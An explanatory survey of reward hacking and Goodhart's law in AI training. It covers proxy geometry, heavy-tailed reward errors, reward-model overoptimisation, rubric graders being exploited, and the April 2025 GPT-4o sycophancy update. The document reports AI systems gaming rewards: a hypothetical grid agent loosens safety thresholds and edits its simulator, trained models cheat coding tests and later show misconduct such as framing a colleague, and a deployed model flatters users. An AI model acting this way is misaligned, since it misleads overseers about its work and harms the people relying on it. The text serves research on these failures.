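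Extremal failure occurs when optimisation reaches behaviour unlike any the designer used to check the proxy. Suppose the quality of an answer x hundred words long is 10x − x², but the designer has seen only answers of 100 to 200 words. Quality rises from 9 to 16 over that range, so the designer sets the reward to the straight line 7x + 2. Quality peaks at 25 at 500 words, where the reward is 37. By 1,000 words, quality has fallen to 0 but the reward has risen to 72. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the relationship between length and quality is the same throughout but the proxy is too simple to describe it.

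They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Their example is an instrument that reads too low when the wind is stronger than its design allows. Another would be a judge that reads only the first 2,000 words of an answer, since it can't penalise errors after that point. Output C is also an extremal failure, because it has much more of the spurious feature than the policy's usual outputs. *Embedded Agency* warns that such failures are hard to anticipate because they can appear abruptly as optimisation increases.

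Causal failure occurs when the designer rewards something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Accurate answers may contain more citations because careful writers check their facts and cite their sources. A policy rewarded for citations learns to add them, but its answers may not become more accurate. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher changes the students' grades, so the grades no longer reflect learning.

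*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the code still passes, creating a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The outage count can still be perfectly accurate, but a low count no longer indicates a safe grid because the agent has changed when shutdowns occur.

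In the adversarial case, someone else exploits the proxy. Suppose a company trains a recommendation system on star ratings as a surrogate for customer satisfaction. Once sellers know that ratings matter, some buy five-star reviews, and training favours those who buy the most. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", named after a story in which British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A trained policy is like the breeders because its incentive comes from the person setting the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that adversarial failures work through the other mechanisms, so the term "adversarial" describes who causes a failure but not how the proxy breaks.

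### Why the path turns

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward often rises at first and then falls. It represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state, so each reward function has a direction in which its return rises fastest. The smaller the angle between two reward functions' directions, the more closely the rewards agree, and at zero degrees they rank all policies identically.

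Only some points are achievable, and these fill a shape with flat sides whose corners are deterministic policies. Training on the proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side. The point then has to move along that side, in a new direction that may lead away from the true objective.

For example, suppose a support agent has six hours a day, and easy tickets take one hour each while hard tickets take two. The proxy is the total number of tickets closed. The designer cares only about hard tickets, because easy ones tend to resolve themselves. The directions of the two rewards are 45 degrees apart.

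An agent that starts from no tickets and follows the steepest increase in the proxy increases both kinds equally, until it closes two easy and two hard tickets a day and has used all its time. After that, it can raise the count only by replacing each hard ticket with two easy ones. It ends up closing six easy tickets a day and no hard ones, so the proxy has risen from 4 to 6 while the true reward has fallen from 2 to 0.

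Karwowski and colleagues prove that each new segment of a steepest-ascent path raises the proxy by less per unit of distance than the segment before. Later segments therefore make a wider angle with the proxy's direction, so they are more likely to lower the true reward.

This also gives a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy, and the next move is at an angle φ to the proxy. The true reward can then be up to θ + φ from the move, and it falls only if that angle exceeds 90 degrees. The move raises the proxy by ‖R‖ · cos φ per unit of distance, where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, so the danger begins when

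proxy gain per unit of distance < ‖R‖ · sin θ

The rule is to stop before the first such move. In the ticket example, ‖R‖ is √2 and θ is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 1. The first move gains about 1.41 per unit of distance, but the second would gain only about 0.45, so the rule stops training at two easy and two hard tickets, just before the true reward would start to fall.

The rule can stop optimisation too early because it has to be safe for every true reward within the angle θ. If easy tickets were worth as much as hard ones, the proxy would be exactly right, but a designer who had allowed for an error of 45 degrees would still stop at four tickets when six were possible.

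Karwowski and colleagues tested the explanation and the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems. They drew pairs of rewards at random, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and used mixtures of the two as proxies for it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of these experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss tended to be smaller when θ was small.

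The 19.3 percent figure is weak evidence about surrogates that designers choose with care, because it comes from random rewards. The rule's guarantee also depends on θ being large enough. If the designer underestimates θ, training can do as much damage as it would without the rule. Estimating θ usually requires evaluating the true reward on some behaviour, and in large environments the frequencies are also hard to estimate.

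The angle also doesn't depend on the policy that training starts from. In the example with outputs A, B and C, the angle between the proxy and the true quality is exactly 90 degrees, and their correlation would be zero if the reference policy gave each output a third of the time. The early improvement happens only because the reference policy rarely gives C.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty keeps training close to the reference policy, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail to limit the damage from a bad proxy when extreme errors are not rare enough. The paper models the proxy score as the true quality plus an error, and the problem can arise when the error has a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a. Financial returns are a standard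 example, while normal distributions have light tails.

Suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. Scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in 100 responses, and otherwise copies the reference policy, raises the average score by more than 10. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.15. A policy that instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses also raises the average by more than 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the probability of exceeding t were exp(−t) instead, both policies would have a KL divergence of about 10.

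If the score is heavy-tailed, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. If quality is light-tailed, such a policy can't be much better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call very high reward with no gain in quality "catastrophic Goodhart", although the policy may be no worse than an untrained one.

Kwa and colleagues' theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. The exact solution would be π₀ · exp(βr)/Z, but a heavy tail makes Z infinite for every positive β. There is therefore no best policy, and the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would probably grow together under an ordinary penalty, which might still allow quality to improve. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target,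 as some systems do. Once the score is large, the policy can then raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme and allowing ordinary quality to fall.

They also prove that weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. The normal example above behaves this way, with an average quality of 4β. The result assumes that a best policy exists at every β, which requires tails lighter than every exponential. With an error tail of exp(−t), Z is already infinite at β = 1.

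*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token strings were roughly normally distributed, as were the larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

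They also searched for inputs that the larger model scored unusually highly. The highest-scoring input they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model, and the policy's average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This is evidence for light tails, but only in two fairly small models. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and the experiments measured the scores, not the errors in them.

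Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it appears to fail in practice. They give an example with light tails and an error that averages zero at every level of quality. Quality is normal with variance 1. The error has variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is always zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors, because excellent responses are much rarer. As the designer raises the minimum score for keeping a response, the average quality of the kept responses levels off at 1 instead of growing. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1 because higher quality within the middling range makes a very high score more likely.

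Outputs A, B and C show that dependent errors can also do harm. Their scores all lie between 0.48 and 0.64, so there is almost no tail. But the proxy understates A's quality by 0.28 and overstates C's by 0.24, so its errors favour the worst output. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the over-optimisation other researchers have measured in language models. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to formalise the law without assuming independence.

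Designers can rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward, and a verifier that returns only 0 or 1 is already bounded. Bounds can distort the task when extreme results matter. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards receives the same penalty for every loss beyond the limit, so it has no incentive to stop a large loss from growing. Bounds also don't correct errors that favour bad outputs.

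### From a misspecified reward to catastrophe

None of these results implies a disaster outside the training run. Most formal work on Goodhart's law, as *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out, does not directly address which models could be informative about outcomes as bad as extinction. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* attempts a general argument about catastrophic outcomes, though not specifically extinction. Its main theorem and the interpretation around it rest on these premises:

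1. The objective scores outcomes only, however the agent brings them about.
2. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
3. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
4. An agent that acts without any knowledge does little harm, while a capable agent that pursues an arbitrary objective does great harm.
5. The value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other.
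6. Which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good.
7. Any particular outcome is unlikely to be attainable, even for an agent that aims for it.

A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two levels in premise 4. The conclusion is that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants.

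The proxy in effect ranks all outcomes, and the agent goes down the list to the first one it can attain. If each outcome is attainable with probability p, it typically has to go through about 1/p entries. Since nobody knows in advance where it will stop, the first 1/p entries all have to be reasonably safe, and the designer has to supply information to make each of them so. The theorem puts the total at no less than

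(1/p) · D

where D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins. One comes up heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with a probability close to what an arbitrary objective would achieve. With a threshold of 0.5 and an arbitrary objective at 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 billion bits.

A person's choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so this would take more than two billion comparisons, which is impractical. Yet the total is only about 290 megabytes of information. The paper suggests that a coding agent would need far more, millions or billions of terabytes, because specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. But D measures the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of one. D would reach a terabyte only if safe outcomes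 were almost unimaginably rare.

Premises 1 to 3 don't hold for every system. Training a model to imitate people doesn't fit premise 1, because this training evaluates the actions themselves. Premise 2 doesn't hold when designers keep revising the reward as they watch the agent, and the paper recommends research on this as a way to avoid the problem. It is an open question whether designers could revise the reward fast enough for a very capable agent.

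Premise 3 is false when a KL penalty or early stopping keeps the policy near its starting point. The paper proves that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can produce better results than an uninformed policy if β is set suitably. It calls this Goldilocks' law. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and β exist, but not how to find them. For outputs A, B and C, the best β is near 29, but a designer who sees only the proxy score sees it rise steadily past that point. The paper also acknowledges that current models are typically frozen after training and don't explicitly maximise an objective in use, although they might behave as if they did.

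The paper's example for premise 4 is a humanoid robot. Controlled by a randomly initialised network, it falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot maximising a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The premise is plausible for a system that can affect the whole world, but it fails for the boat in CoastRunners, which can do little damage whatever it maximises.

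Premise 6 is hard to assess. People's preferences developed around outcomes that people can bring about, so how attainable an outcome is may well be related to how much people value it. But a much more capable system could attain outcomes that nobody has had reason to think about.

The argument depends most on premises 5 and 7, and premise 5 is false as stated, since a reward model is useful only because it generalises from the outcomes in its training data to similar ones. The paper therefore proves a second version, which divides outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the value of one group gives no information about another. The relevant quantity is then the probability p of attaining some outcome in a given group.

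The paper argues that this probability is still tiny, but only by assuming that in each possible environment, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. That assumption is doubtful because a group can be attainable even when a particular outcome in it isn't. An agent would find it practically impossible to produce one exact record of everything that happens to an electricity grid over a year, because the record contains so many irrelevant details. But a competent agent could usually produce one of the vast number of records in which the grid stays up and nobody tampers with the thresholds. If p is 0.5 for a group like that, the lower bound falls from 2.3 billion bits to fewer than 5. The bound then no longer shows that a safe objective is out of reach, although a designer would still have to state one that the agent couldn't satisfy in some unintended way.

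## Surrogates optimised too far in experiments and product training

It is hard to measure how far training has moved a policy away from the intended objective, so in two experiments from 2022, researchers used a second reward to represent that objective. They trained policies on a flawed substitute for this reward and measured how the reward itself changed.

### Sudden failures in more capable learners

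Pan and colleagues tested their nine misspecified rewards in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and insulin treatment, and in the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward, they trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. In some environments, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the learner's actions or the quality of its observations.

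In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell abruptly. In the traffic simulation that rewarded average speed instead of short commutes, small networks learned to merge onto the highway by slowing the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size left their car standing on the ramp. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this.

In the pandemic simulation, the larger network imposed social distancing before infections became visible and kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward includes the political cost of restricting people without an obvious reason. Someone who cared less about that cost might call the larger network's policy an improvement.

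More capable learners did not always do worse on the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the learner for surviving as long as possible without shooting, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points. However, some learners found a bug that held the plane still at the start while the game ran on. They earned a high proxy reward for doing nothing, a failure caused by both the simulator and the reward.

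Longer training on another Riverraid proxy, which penalised jerky movement too lightly, eventually lowered the true reward, even though this proxy is not among the five failures. A proxy that looks harmless as networks get bigger can therefore still do harm with longer training.

### Scaling laws for learned reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied the same effect in language models. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the gold model scored both and the higher-scoring one was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

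They then optimised a language model's responses against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The formulas that fitted the change in gold score were

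best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b, twice the peak's d. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times the peak's d. The KL divergence at which the gain reaches zero is 4 times the KL divergence at the peak for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

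The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the formula also gives the number of samples beyond which the gold score falls. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. The gain disappears at a divergence of 16, or about 24 million responses.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

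Larger reward models gave better gold scores. For reinforcement learning, *a* could stay the same for all sizes while only *b* varied. A small change in *b* has a large effect. With *a* = 1, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the amount of data, often the easiest thing for a designer to change.

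A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence. This seems to conflict with the traffic simulation, where larger networks found worse exploits, but the two experiments differed in design. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, both starting from fine-tuned language models, while Pan and colleagues compared many networks that had no such starting point.

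The proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, so they could also learn its mistakes. If the gold model overrated confident answers, a policy could raise both scores by sounding confident, and this would look like progress. Human raters might therefore have noticed a decline in quality before the gold score fell. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike people's. The experiment shows that the surrogate failed relative to the gold model, but not how well the gold model matched what people want.

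*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It judged responses by GPT-4's preferences and found the same rise and fall. The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for that formula's logarithm.

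### Rubrics that graders misapply

Many recent systems use a language-model judge to grade open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. The reward can be wrong if the judge misapplies the rubric or the rubric leaves out something important.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two faults in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers but was not used in training. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria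 and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92 percent of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria an answer had newly satisfied according to the grader were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. In medicine with the weak grader, the share rose about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the one with 7 billion.

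The share can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the grader. Once a policy stops improving, it produces fewer genuine new successes, so the grader's random errors make up more of the new credits. The weak grader's scores kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off, which is stronger evidence of exploitation.

HealthBench, an external test, supports the same conclusion. It consists of medical conversations, which GPT-4.1 graded here against criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316. Even the model that hacked the weak grader still scored higher than before training, so this failure was much milder than the collapse Cheng and colleagues saw when they added up step scores.

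GPT-5.4 described the grader's error in each of the 53,447 cases where the grader gave credit that the panel rejected. In 36 percent, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some, such as giving a drug's dose without the required warning. In 35 percent, the grader credited something that the answer never stated. In 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic instead of the specific point. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both.

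The errors attributed to the strong grader are less certain. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the strong grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so the panel may sometimes have been wrong when the two disagreed during training.

### Rubrics that leave things out

Better grading did not solve the other problem. When the panel of three models applied the rubrics, it rated the answers of the model trained with the strong medical grader better than the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts. When it compared the answers without rubrics, it rated the original model's better on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by about 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

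Criteria that check that something is present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90 percent of the rubrics' weight. About 9 percent went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 28 to 43 percent, while the share of other criteria met fell from 52 to 50 percent. Answers also became 2.8 times as long. An incomplete rubric can explain this pattern, but the researchers did not test that explanation by changing the weights and training again.

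The comparison without rubrics wasn't neutral either. Its judges had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, so they were looking for faults that the rubrics mostly didn't cover. These faults matter in medical advice, but different instructions might have produced a smaller gap.

The problem with the weak grader came from the surrogate, which was wrong about whether answers met the rubric, but with the strong grader the problem came mostly from the rubric itself, which served as the task reward.

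Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that doesn't need a panel. They sample ten answers to each prompt from the current model with the rubric in its context, then measure the probability the model assigns to each answer with and without the rubric. The difference in average log-probability per token is the "self-internalization gap". It approaches zero as the model learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

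Across the four main runs, this signal correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak grader's score gave no sign that training should stop. But the signal depends on the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits. With the strong grader, the signal kept improving to the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The study trained only one model in each setting, so it doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

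### Judges with a known bias

A real judge has many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one bias at a time. An ordinary judge gave each answer a rubric score, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, praise of the answer and a rigid format. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the total and tracked the rubric score and the bonus separately.

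The researchers tested all four biases on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. It didn't learn to use blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the rigid format on HealthBench, perhaps because they were too rare there for the policy to discover during training. They defined the onset of hacking as the step by which the total had diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

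| Training tasks | Feature that earns the bonus | Onset of hacking (step) | Odds ratio | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |

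The odds ratio is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. Hacking mostly started earlier in runs with a higher ratio. One explanation is that when training reinforces good answers, it also reinforces whatever tends to come with them. If so, a policy first finds the biases that look least suspicious at the start. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly.

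After the onset, the share of answers with the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points in 100 steps. The rigid format spread more slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained policy to use each feature, it produced the rigid format only 66 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent or more for the others. Lack of skill can therefore slow an exploit, but this offers less protection as models improve.

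The test score on VerInstruct tasks comes from IFBench, where the original model scored 31.7, the model trained without a bonus scored 33.3, and all three hacked models scored below the original. On HealthBench, the original scored 42.8 and the model trained without a bonus scored 47.4. The models that learned to use particular words or blessing phrases still scored slightly above the original, so training against a biased judge lost most of the possible gain but did not make the model worse overall.

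Another test, Arena-Hard, was misleading because a designer who relied on it would have chosen the hacked model. In this test, a language model compares pairs of answers. The VerInstruct model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suggest that the evaluator may share some of the biases that training exploited.

The researchers also built an agent that reads training logs to find when hacking begins. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and narrows down when the change began. With the best underlying model, its six estimates were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the rigid-format run, where hacking developed gradually.

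Monitors that examined each training step separately missed the hacking in all three HealthBench runs, even when they could see the scores. A single answer that ends with a blessing looks harmless, and the problem becomes visible when the log shows blessings growing steadily more common. All six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so the comparison can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm during training without hacking. The agent also had to find only one bias at a time.

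### Shaping rewards written by language models

Designers increasingly ask language models to write reward functions. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a task description and asked it for a Python function that rewards intermediate progress. The main tasks were small grid worlds where the learner must, for example, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers trained learners with PPO and usually ran each method ten times.

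In one common failure, which they call reward flooding, the function repeatedly rewards the same achievement. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and is supposed to be 0.2 for picking up the key. If the function gives 0.2 at every step while the learner holds the key, the learner can collect 20 by standing still for 100 steps. The function could prevent this by recording that it has already given the bonus, but nothing ensures that the language model writes it that way. In another common failure, the function misinterprets the information that the environment provides, so it rewards the wrong event or none. Such functions are not potential-based, so the invariance theorem does not cover them.

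Adding a badly designed surrogate sometimes lowered the success rate even though the task reward alone was adequate. In LavaGap, where the learner must cross a gap in a strip of lava, it succeeded 64 percent of the time on the task reward alone and 38 percent with a reward function written in one attempt. In a small key-and-door task, the success rate fell from 99.8 to 85 percent.

The proposed remedy is to debug the reward function like a program. After a short training run, an automatic check tests for warning signs, such as an average shaped reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20 percent. The language model then revises its function, up to three times. On a larger key-and-door task, this raised success from 2.3 percent without shaping to 97.6 percent. On a corridor task, success rose from 31.2 percent with one attempt to 86.7 percent, although the result varied widely between runs.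 On LavaGap, the revised functions reached 54 percent, still below the result without shaping.

Much of the improvement may come from warning the language model about common mistakes rather than diagnosing the one it made. In a further test, the researchers gave the one-attempt method the same warnings and a full description of the environment, then compared it with repeated revision on two tasks, using three language models. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Using the same number of language model calls to produce several candidate functions worked about as well as repeated revision.

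The automatic check can itself be wrong. In tasks such as making a simulated robot run, the learner earns reward for speed and there is no moment of success. A rule that treats high reward without successes as a sign of hacking then raises a false alarm, and the language model starts repairing a reward function that may have been working. Replacing the rule with one based on the trend in returns removed these false alarms but didn't reliably improve the robots' running.

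### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. It completed the release the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company monitored the update for two days and by Sunday was sure that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

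OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above an agreeable one, and each of two new signals favours the agreeable answer by 0.6 points. The candid answer still leads by 0.4 with either new signal alone, but the agreeable answer leads by 0.2 with both, so testing each change separately would miss the problem.

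OpenAI says it believes this, but calls it an early assessment. It says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Its two accounts don't give the weights of the signals or describe training runs that left out one change at a time. OpenAI therefore established that the update was sycophantic and included the new reward, but not how much of the sycophancy the new reward caused.

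The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also says OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models. The later account describes the reward as additional, so it isn't clear exactly how OpenAI's use of the ratings changed.

OpenAI is more definite about why its checks failed. Its automatic tests of behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it. The company had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made them part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style.

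OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing results from a small group of users given the new version with results from the old one. The new version did well, but the measures in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used for the new reward. If users tend to approve of flattery, training on that reward makes the model flatter more, and the added flattery then counts as an improvement in the test.

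The test results were positive, but the testers had doubts. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The surrogate was probably one cause, because immediate approval is a poor measure of whether an answer serves the user. The way OpenAI combined its rewards may also have contributed. The tests were certainly inadequate, since they allowed the release. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good.

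### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In the cases above, training produced more of the behaviour that the flawed reward favoured. More seriously, a model that learns to cheat on one task may start to behave badly elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reports that models learned to exploit flaws in the company's own coding environments and then misbehaved in unrelated evaluations.

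Outside researchers could not inspect Anthropic's models or training environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion.

The models worked on programming-contest problems in an environment that the researchers had deliberately left open to three hacks. A model earned 4 points for passing the tests, whether it solved the problem or used a hack, and 1 point for putting its reasoning in the right format. The flaw was in the task reward, because a program could pass the tests without working.

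As in Anthropic's study, the models could learn about the hacks in two ways. In the "prompted" version, the instructions described the hacks but told the models not to use them. In the other version, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the hacks. The instructions during reinforcement learning didn't mention the hacks.

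All four models learned to hack in the prompted version under most of the KL penalties tried. So when cheating was rewarded, neither an instruction not to cheat nor a modest penalty for moving away from the starting policy was enough to prevent it. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The researchers then tested for wider misconduct with adapted versions of Anthropic's six evaluations, in which gibberish and misread questions no longer counted as misconduct. In the prompted version, the worst overall rate was 6.4 percent. With the documents, one run of the smaller Olmo model reached 12.8 percent. That figure matches a simple average of the six evaluations, so the one on framing a colleague, with a rate of 65 percent, contributed almost 11 of the 12.8 points. The overall rate therefore reflects one severe problem more than a general change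 in behaviour.

The researchers also trained models in the same environment with the hacks disabled, to separate the effect of hacking from the effect of training itself. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was significantly more misaligned after learning to hack than after training without the hacks. The evidence for the smaller model was weaker because its comparison model had also become slightly more misaligned.

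Training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, raised the misconduct rates of the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models. Anthropic had reported no such effect in its own models. In another version, which the researchers ran by mistake, models trained on the documents also received the prompts about the hacks. All of them learned to hack. The smaller Olmo model's misconduct rate reached 14.8 percent, but the larger GPT-OSS model's rate fell.

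Golechha and colleagues conclude that their models consistently learned to hack but showed wider misconduct only inconsistently. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives a stronger impression, warning that local exploits can spontaneously escalate into severe misbehaviour. The replication doesn't refute Anthropic's result, because it used different models and training and had only two document-trained runs per model. But it suggests that the spread of misconduct depends on more than whether a model has learned to cheat.

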